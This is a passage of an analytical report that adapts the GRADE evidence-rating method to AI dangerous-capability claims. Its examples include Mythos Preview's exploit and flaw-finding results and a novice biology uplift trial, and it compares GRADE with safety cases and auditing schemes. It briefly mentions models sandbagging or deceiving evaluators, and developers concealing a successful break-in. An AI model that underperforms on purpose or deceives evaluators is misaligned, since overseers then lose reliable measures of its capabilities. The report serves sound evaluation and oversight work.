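When controlled evidence gives only low or very low certainty, Guyatt and colleagues advise reviewers to consider observational evidence too. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Epoch AI counted serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations that used the model, and found 142% more in April 2026 than in the 2025 baseline and 262% more in May. This evidence starts at low certainty because these organisations also put much more effort into the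 search, and Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits.

Results also varied. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that were not real. Most results still favour the model, so raters do not lower certainty for inconsistency. They lower it for publication bias because Anthropic chose which of the results from about 50 partners to highlight. This evidence is also rated very low certainty.

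In a separate experiment, David and Gervais (2026, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*) tested whether three other models could rediscover six flaws that Anthropic had credited Mythos Preview with finding. They gave each model the file containing the flaw. GPT-5.5 found the target flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a model labelled Claude Opus 4.7 in 1 of 18, and Kimi K2 in none. However, the identifier for the second model appears to belong to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025.

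Each model had only three attempts per flaw. Anthropic had found one of the six flaws, in the operating system OpenBSD, during about a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total. A model with a 1% chance of finding a flaw per run would fail three times in a row 97% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed within a thousand runs. David and Gervais also did not test Mythos Preview, and they chose flaws it was already known to have found, so their results are weak evidence of how much better it is than the models they tested.

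### Novices in the laboratory

In this example, help counts as important if it at least doubles the share of novices who succeed. The best evidence is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the eight-week laboratory trial described earlier. Its evidence starts at high certainty because the trial was randomised.

The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI, and the researchers counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, which could have hidden some uplift, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion. Raters therefore do not lower certainty for risk of bias.

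They do not lower it for inconsistency either, because the pilot at Los Alamos was too small to contradict the trial.

The trial is direct evidence for a claim about access to mid-2025 models. The lack of safety classifiers does not weaken a claim that the models gave no important help. A claim about building a weapon would lose at least one level, because the trial tested only separate exercises.

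Imprecision is the main problem. The interval for the ratio of success rates, 0.24 to 2.62, includes a doubling, which would make the claim false. The result also depends on just nine successes, so raters lower certainty by two levels.

The researchers registered the main outcome in advance and published a disappointing result, so raters have no reason to suspect publication bias. The final rating is low.

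For a leading model of December 2026, only the judgment about indirectness changes. The proposed rules lower certainty by two levels unless someone has shown that the new model makes the same mistakes that held novices back in 2025. Because certainty was already low, it can fall only one level, to very low.

### Summary of findings

GRADE reviewers present their results in a summary-of-findings table. The table should give relative and absolute effects, the certainty for each outcome, the reasons for rating it up or down, and a plain-language summary, according to HIFA's *BMJ* (2025), a notice that reprints the main points of the last two Core GRADE papers.

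| Claim | Relative effect (95% interval) | Absolute effect | Certainty and reasons | In plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview exploits at least twice as many known flaws | 15 (4.7 to 48), with defences on | 50 per 1,000 flaws, against 3 | Moderate: indirectness (1 level) | Mythos Preview likely exploits at least twice as many known flaws as earlier models |
| Mythos Preview finds at least twice as many new flaws | 2.2 to 2.4 (about 1.9 to 2.8), for basic crashes | 85 crashes per 1,000 entry points, against 36 to 39 | Very low: indirectness (2), imprecision (1) | It is very uncertain whether Mythos Preview finds twice as many new flaws for the same effort |
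| Mid-2025 models do not double novices' success | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 14 fewer successes per 1,000 novices (99 fewer to 69 more) | Low: imprecision (2) | Mid-2025 models may give novices no important help |
| A leading model of December 2026 does not double novices' success | No trial, so the estimate above is the best available | Unknown | Very low: imprecision (2), indirectness (2) | It is very uncertain whether a current model gives novices important help |

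Absolute effects depend on the starting risk. Suppose 1 in 1,000 novices outside a well-equipped laboratory would succeed without AI (an invented figure). At the top of the trial's interval, AI would add about 1.6 successes per 1,000 people. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people might try and how much harm each could do.

### Large effects and rising scores

None of the four ratings went up. Mozilla's tenfold increase would qualify for a two-level upgrade under GRADE's rule for large effects. But an organisation can easily run a model ten or a hundred times as often as before, so spending alone might produce a tenfold increase. The adapted method should therefore apply the rule only when effort was equal. Controlled comparisons with equal effort already start with a high rating, so the rule has little use for capability claims.

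Guyatt and colleagues also describe treatments whose benefit is obvious because patients almost always did badly without them, such as insulin for a dangerous complication of diabetes. AISI's expert-level hacking tasks are a reasonable parallel, because no model could complete any of them before April 2025 and Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. That is convincing evidence of progress since early 2025, but not of a doubling since the previous model.

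A score that rises steadily with computation resembles a dose-response gradient. When Wang and colleagues extended the ExploitGym time limit to six hours, Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks well after the second hour, while Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 successes within the first 30 minutes. A model that remembers a published solution should need little time, so late successes are some evidence of real skill. But more time also gives a model more chances to find a shortcut, just as heavier coffee drinkers in the cancer studies also smoked more. Raters can use the curve when they judge risk of bias, but it is not a separate reason to raise certainty.

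For an inability claim, a flat curve can support the one-level increase proposed earlier for a large shortfall, but it should not justify a second increase.

The novice trial had no clear dose-response gradient. Participants who used more tokens per session had somewhat higher odds of growing cells successfully (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). But participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a real benefit.

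### How much depends on one judgment

Each final rating would change if raters decided one disputed question differently.

| Claim | Disputed question | Rating given | Rating with the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known flaws | Could defences missing from the tests remove Mythos Preview's lead? | Moderate | High |
| Finding new flaws | Did Anthropic leave out partners with weaker results? | Very low | Low |
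| Novices with mid-2025 models | Is the smallest important uplift a doubling or a tripling? | Low | High |
| Novices with a current model | Has the new model overcome the problems that held novices back in 2025? | Very low | Low |

The third rating changes the most. The upper end of the interval is 2.62, so the data are compatible with a doubling but not a tripling. The right threshold depends on how much extra risk people will accept, which further analysis of the trial could not settle. Raters should therefore set the threshold before they see the results.

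The choice of comparator can also change a rating. The claim about exploits compares Mythos Preview with models available before it. GPT-5.5 exploited 120 flaws in ExploitGym with defences off and 21 with them on. Mythos Preview exploited only 2.1 times as many as GPT-5.5 with defences on, with an approximate interval from 1.3 to 3.6. If GPT-5.5 were the comparator, raters would lower certainty by another level, to low. On AISI's company network, the two models each averaged about 22 steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

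### Expiry dates for inability ratings

An inability rating can become outdated when developers release better models or when attackers can afford more computation. The proposed extension gives each rating an expiry date based on its safety margin. If the top of a model's interval is a two-hour time horizon and the decision threshold is eight hours (invented figures), the margin is a factor of four. The margin is also four if evaluators used four times as much computation as the attacker could afford.

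months until better models use up the margin = doubling time × log₂(margin)

months until falling costs use up the margin = 12 × ln(margin) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

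| Safety margin | Expiry from better models | Expiry from falling costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 3.2 months |
| 4 times | 7.2 months | 6.5 months |
| 10 times | 12.0 months | 10.8 months |

If both apply, the rating expires on the earlier date. The cost estimate includes the effect of switching to newer, cheaper models, so it suits claims about whatever an attacker can buy rather than about one fixed model. Ratings of a fixed model should last longer, although people may still find better ways to use it.

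Both rates are uncertain. METR says its trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks, and its original data gave a doubling time of about seven months. AISI estimated in November 2025 that time horizons for hacking were doubling every eight months, but revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. With a margin of four, that revision would shorten a rating's life from 16 months to about nine. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly cost reductions of 3.23-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 24.5-fold on another. At those rates, the same margin would last about 14 months and five months respectively. It is safer to use the faster plausible rate, because retesting too late may leave a dangerous model unnoticed, while retesting too early wastes some money.

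Ratings that depend on restricted access to a model also need a time limit. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a home graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. A claim that ordinary people cannot get a certain capability should therefore expire within a year of a leading model reaching it.

The novice trial has no safety margin, because its interval already includes a doubling. One option is to have ratings without a margin expire after one doubling time. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, so a rating applied to the newest models would have expired around 10 December, ten weeks before the paper appeared, or in late March 2026 with METR's original seven-month doubling time. Neither date is precise, because METR mostly measures software tasks and nobody has published a similar trend for laboratory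 help.

When a rating expires, readers should treat certainty in the inability claim as very low until someone tests the model again, but expiry is not evidence that the model has become dangerous.

### From certainty to a decision

In Core GRADE 7, Guyatt reserves strong recommendations mostly for high or moderate certainty. When certainty is low, a panel's recommendation is conditional except in special circumstances, but it can still be a recommendation to act.

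Suppose that restricting a model costs society 1 unit, that unrestricted misuse would cost 100 units if the model is dangerous, and that the restriction would prevent 80% of that harm (all invented figures). The restriction is worth its cost if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds:

1 ÷ (0.8 × 100) = 1.25%

A panel with low certainty that a model is safe could hardly put the chance of danger below 1.25%, so it could recommend the restriction without concluding that the model is probably dangerous. If the restriction caused a loss of 40 units, the chance of danger would have to exceed 50% to justify it, and the same evidence might not be enough.

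The rating for current models and novices suits a conditional recommendation of this kind. A developer could keep its safeguards on sensitive biology questions while it funds a new trial, and relax them if the trial finds no important uplift. Publishing the model's weights is irreversible, so it calls for more caution. The possibility of catastrophic, irreversible harm might reasonably count as one of Guyatt's special circumstances, in which a panel could make a strong recommendation despite low certainty.

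The moderate rating for Mythos Preview's exploits could support a strong recommendation to restrict the model, but a complete ban would have denied defenders a tool that Anthropic and its partners had used to find more than ten thousand serious flaws. However, software maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by late May. General access could have let attackers find and exploit flaws faster than maintainers could repair them. Giving defenders early access offered some of the benefit with less of the risk.

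Anthropic said in May 2026 that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. In June it released Fable, a model of the same class, to the public with new safeguards. The evidence that these models could write exploits had not weakened. Anthropic changed its decision because it believed it could now limit the harm.

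## How reliable the ratings are and how other methods compare

The ratings of the evidence on Mythos Preview and on AI help for novices each depended on one disputed judgment, so another careful rater could have reached a different rating. Medical researchers have measured how often GRADE raters agree and whether findings rated high-certainty hold up better than others. Nobody appears to have done either for dangerous-capability evaluations.

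### Agreement between raters

Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) report the most favourable result in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*. Fifteen members of the GRADE Working Group and 10 students of health research methods rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of two raters rose from 0.27 with impressions to 0.72 with GRADE among members, and from 0.31 to 0.66 among students. With four raters using GRADE, it was about 0.8. Having pairs of raters agree on a joint rating did not improve reliability.

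These raters had all completed two training exercises, and many were experts in the method. They also saw the evidence twice, which may explain part of the improvement.

Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, found much weaker agreement when they applied GRADE to three of their own reviews. Two experienced reviewers independently rated the evidence in each. The table gives kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa can't be calculated where one reviewer gave every item the same rating, so in those cases the table gives the percentage of matching ratings instead.

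| Judgment | Bronchiolitis | Shoulder tendon tears | Hip fracture pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall certainty | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

Reviewers had difficulty rating precision in all three reviews. They often had no pooled result and no accepted threshold, and they were unsure whether the usual rules applied to evidence of no effect. They also disagreed about the bottom of the scale. Some gave "low" to any evidence at all and used "very low" only for questions with no evidence. Core GRADE has since clarified much of this, but people rating evidence about AI models will often face the same difficulties, especially with claims that a model lacks a capability.

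More recent studies suggest that GRADE is still slow and partly subjective. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis*, had 13 assessors use GRADE to rate comparisons of several treatments at once. Agreement between assessors ranged from 0.49 to 0.70, and the median time per network of comparisons ranged from 160 to 481 minutes. CINeMA, a semi-automated alternative, was usually faster, but agreement on the largest network was only 0.02. Battain, Lamiani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the same assessors in *An exploratory descriptive survey on the use of GRADE and CINeMA*. The assessors, fewer than half of whom had used GRADE before, described it as transparent but time-consuming and open to subjectivity.

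Raters also make errors that better training could prevent. They rely too heavily on I², overlook whether the sample is large enough, and treat each domain as a yes-or-no question even when the problem is borderline. Siedler, Tangri and colleagues (2025) found that only one in three systematic reviews in the highest-impact medical journals assessed certainty at all, and some of those did not make clear how they used the individual domains.

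### Whether high-certainty findings last

Raters can agree and still be wrong, so *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) tested whether ratings predict which findings will hold up in new research. The researchers took 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had rated as high certainty, each with more than eight randomised trials. They recreated earlier stages of the research by including only the first few trials, which produced 160 sets of evidence. Two raters who did not know the final result graded each set, and the researchers checked whether the early estimate was close to the final one.

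Experts expected at least 86% of high-certainty findings to remain stable, but 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition of stability. They expected no more than 33% of very low certainty findings to remain stable, but 54% did by the strictest definition.

The researchers also calculated a concordance index, which is the chance that a finding that remained stable had a higher rating than one that did not, with ties counted as half. GRADE scored 0.56 to 0.58, while random guessing would score 0.5.

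This test was somewhat biased against GRADE. Every topic eventually reached high certainty, so the sample left out questions on which the evidence stayed poor. The final estimates also included the early trials, which made large changes less likely. Both features could make weak early evidence look unusually stable. Only 17 sets had a high rating, so their figure is imprecise.

*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024) avoids the first problem. It compares 150 Cochrane reviews with their later updates, whatever their rating.

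| Original certainty | Reviews | Same direction and statistical significance after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

High-certainty findings were clearly the most stable, but the other three levels did not follow the expected order. The number of serious limitations was a better guide to stability. Findings with none stayed the same in 93% of cases, compared with 75% for those with one, 68% for two and 62% for three. This is a good reason to publish the judgment on each domain as well as the final level.

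These results are a problem for the adapted method, which starts inability claims at low certainty and can raise them by only one level. Almost every such claim will therefore fall in the range where medicine's ratings have predicted stability least well. A developer shouldn't assume that "low" is much safer than "very low" until someone has tested the distinction on AI models.

### Criticism of GRADE as a whole

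A letter to *The BMJ* responding to Guyatt's introduction to Core GRADE argues that people often use the method to lend credibility to flawed studies. Its main example is breast cancer screening, which US guidance recommends even though, in the author's view, the trials lacked proper control groups. The author wants guideline panels to call for better trials when existing ones have even slight flaws.

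The example is weak evidence of misuse because, according to the letter itself, GRADE is not formally applied to breast cancer screening. But the concern is reasonable, since a developer could rate a poor hacking test on five domains, call the result "moderate certainty" and make the test look more scientific than it was.

The GRADE Working Group argues that a systematic and explicit approach can help to prevent errors and make judgments easier to criticise, which is a more modest claim than that raters will always agree. In the Mythos Preview example, a critic can see that the rating for exploits fell one level because the tests left out some real defences, and can dispute that reason. An unexplained statement that the evidence is "fairly strong" is much harder to criticise.

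Even if a developer publishes its reasons for a rating, outsiders cannot check them if it withholds the transcripts. And if two raters disagree about whether a model should be released, explaining their ratings may not settle it, so someone still has to make the decision.

### Few independent raters and little time

Adding raters improves reliability only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two raters each have a 20% chance (an invented figure) of wrongly accepting a poorly supported claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept it is 4%. If both work for the developer and trust the same incomplete logs, that chance could be nearly 20%, and their agreement would still look reassuring.

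Independent raters are hard to find because outside evaluators often depend on developers for access, and developers may compete with each other. One option is to have at least one rater from outside AI, such as an experienced GRADE reviewer, and one technical expert with no financial ties to the developer. They would rate the evidence separately and publish both ratings if they still disagreed after discussion.

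Speed is a smaller obstacle, because even 481 minutes is only about a working day and most of the expiry dates proposed earlier were months away. Collecting the evidence and negotiating access would probably take longer than rating it.

Automated raters could save time. Oliveira dos Santos, Belo and colleagues (2025) built one that agreed with human GRADE ratings in 63.2% of cases across 115 Cochrane reviews, with a kappa of 0.44. Human raters agreed with each other about as well in Hartling and colleagues' bronchiolitis review. But an AI rater could share weaknesses with the model under evaluation, so it would be a poor substitute for an independent person.

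### A retrospective test of the adaptation

The design that Gartlehner and colleagues used could also show whether the adapted ratings are worth anything. The proposed test would have five steps:

1. Collect claims about models released at least a year ago, and give each a threshold and a named attacker.
2. Assemble only the evidence that existed on the day of release.
3. Have at least two raters grade each claim without seeing later results.
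4. Test the same version of each model again, with the best elicitation the named attacker could now use.
5. Count how many claims the new results overturned at each level of certainty.

An inability claim would be overturned if the same model passed the threshold, and a capability claim if the model's original success turned out to come from leaked answers or cheating. A newer model's success would not overturn an inability claim, because it shows only that the rating has expired.

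The fourth step is essential because researchers rarely go back to an old model that seemed harmless, so a claim may survive only because nobody challenged it. Evaluators would need to retest a random sample with equal effort. Retesting would be easiest for models with downloadable weights, since a company may withdraw or change a model it hosts.

Suppose raters give 60 inability claims low certainty and another 60 very low certainty, and retesting overturns 12 of the first group and 27 of the second (invented figures).

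| Certainty at release | Claims that survived | Claims overturned | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48 | 12 | 20% |
| Very low | 33 | 27 | 45% |

Pairing each of the 81 surviving claims with each of the 39 overturned ones gives 3,159 pairs. The surviving claim had the higher rating in 48 × 27, or 1,296, of these pairs, and the ratings tied in 1,467.

concordance index = (1,296 + 1,467 ÷ 2) ÷ 3,159 ≈ 0.64

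So an index of 0.64 can correspond to a difference that would matter a great deal to a regulator. The index is low partly because two levels produce many ties. Detecting a difference between 20% and 45% would take about 51 claims in each group, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for clinical trials. Finding that many well-documented claims could be difficult.

Raters would also recognise famous models and remember what happened to them. Using reviewers from outside AI and removing model names from the evidence could help. The test would also have to exclude cases that shaped the method's rules. For example, the adapted method would give very low certainty to an inability claim based on AISI's hacking tests with the low token cap. That rating would be little evidence that the method works, because its rules on computing budgets came partly from those tests.

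### Safety cases and Assurance 2.0

Suppose a developer claims that Model A poses no unacceptable hacking risk because it failed to take over any of ten practice networks. A GRADE rating would cover how well those failures support a claim about what the model can do. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, would also cover the steps from that capability claim to the conclusion about risk.

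In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the developer splits the risk into known and novel kinds of attack. For known kinds, it names the easiest routes to harm, chooses test tasks to represent them and reports the results. Nobody can test for novel kinds in advance, so the developer has to show that it will monitor for them and can respond. The developer also lists defeaters, which are specific reasons the argument might fail. Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical limits on risk because they do not think anyone can yet evaluate such limits reliably.

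Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to add numbers. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and assessing confidence in them, to part of the same hacking template. That part had seven components, and the conclusion needed all of them to hold. They combined confidence in two ways:

product: p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

sum of doubts: 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

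To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component, whether it multiplies the confidence levels together or subtracts the sum of the doubts from 100%. With 90% confidence in each component, multiplying gives 48% and subtracting the doubts gives 30%. Multiplying assumes that the components are independent, while subtracting the doubts gives a cautious lower limit even if they are not.

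Barrett and colleagues think developers would struggle to justify 99.3% for judgments about the future, and this was only a fragment of a full safety case. Using several different arguments for the same claim could help. If two independent arguments each had a 10% chance of failing, both would fail only 1% of the time. The researchers also used language models to simulate an expert panel and estimate probabilities, which makes the process easier to repeat but does not make the estimates correct.

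GRADE usually gives a conclusion the lowest rating among its inputs, which can overstate certainty. If a conclusion requires seven claims to be true and each has moderate certainty, this rule gives the conclusion moderate certainty too, although the chance that at least one claim is wrong could be high. The adapted method should lower the rating further when a conclusion depends on many uncertain claims.

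GRADE is better than a safety case for assessing the evidence behind each claim. A developer writes a safety case to support a conclusion and may choose favourable studies, whereas GRADE reviewers have to collect all the relevant studies and apply common rules. The two methods could be used together, with GRADE certainty ratings for the individual claims and a safety case for the argument that connects them. Outside critics would still need to look for missing claims, as Barrett and colleagues recommend.

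### AI Assurance Levels

The developer of Model A could also have hidden a successful break-in. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much an auditor takes on trust. AAL-1 reflects the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2, the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to private information and less reliance on the company's statements. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to matter, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

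A GRADE rater can lower certainty for suspected missing results but has no scale for how thoroughly anyone looked for them. Auditors also examine matters outside a capability claim, including information security and how a company uses its models internally. Brundage and colleagues warn that some findings could become misleading within days or weeks, so they want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. Under the adapted method, a rating of Model A should likewise expire when the developer updates the model or someone publishes a much better scaffold, even if the rating's expiry date is months away.

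A high assurance level does not strengthen weak evidence. Even if an auditor confirmed every log from the ten practice networks, the failures would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 26% on similar networks, so readers need both the certainty rating and the assurance level.

### AgentStripes

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) assesses how well developers have engineered a particular release of an AI agent. It rates 40 features from 0 to 3, such as limits on how long the agent can run and approval for consequential actions. It records the strength of the evidence separately, from E0 through documentation (E1) and code (E2) to independent testing (E5b). A safeguard that looks excellent in the documentation but hasn't been tested would get a 3 for quality and E1 for evidence. Fixed rules then combine the ratings into a level from 0 to 7 stripes.

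When the researchers applied the method to 30 public agents, they had only code and documentation, so no agent could get more than two stripes. Eighteen agents received a level, and the other 12 were undetermined because the language models used as judges had not seen the necessary files.

When the judges saw the same evidence twice, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same, but when the evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. A study of agreement between GRADE raters could miss this problem, since the raters normally all see the same evidence. Researchers who test the adapted method should therefore also have separate teams collect the evidence.

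AgentStripes also distinguishes a feature that failed from one that nobody could check, and reports a range of levels when a feature couldn't be checked. The adapted method treats missing information as a "no", so an undocumented test can look as bad as a careless one. When information is missing, raters could give two ratings, one that counts the missing answers as "no" and one that leaves them out.

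AgentStripes cannot replace a certainty rating for Model A, because it measures neither what the underlying model can do nor whether enough tests were run. Naik and colleagues have not yet validated its levels and do not recommend them for deployment decisions.

| Method | What it grades | What it adds to GRADE | What GRADE adds to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case with Assurance 2.0 | The argument for an overall conclusion | Links between claims, and a search for reasons they might fail | Common rules for weighing all the studies |
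| AI Assurance Levels | The depth of an audit | How far the auditor relied on the company | Whether honest results are strong enough |
| AgentStripes | The engineering of one agent release | A separate score for how someone checked each feature | Rules for imprecision and conflicting results |

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can use it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and commits signatories to evaluations with high scientific and technical rigour, which includes internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These criteria overlap with GRADE's domains. Weak internal validity mostly corresponds to risk of bias, and weak external validity mostly corresponds to indirectness.

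The commitments on elicitation resemble the signalling questions proposed earlier. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods to reduce the risks of weak elicitation and of deception by the model, including sandbagging. They must also match the elicitation that relevant attackers could manage and the tools people are expected to use with the model. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for uncertainties such as weak elicitation.

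A completed set of signalling questions, with the evidence for each answer, could therefore help a developer to show what it had done. The overall certainty rating would be less useful for this, because a developer could have only low certainty that its model lacks a capability even after following every commitment on elicitation. Another developer could have high certainty that its model has one after a single careless attempt that produced a verified success.

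It would also be a mistake for regulators to require a minimum rating, because developers could meet it simply by narrowing their claims.
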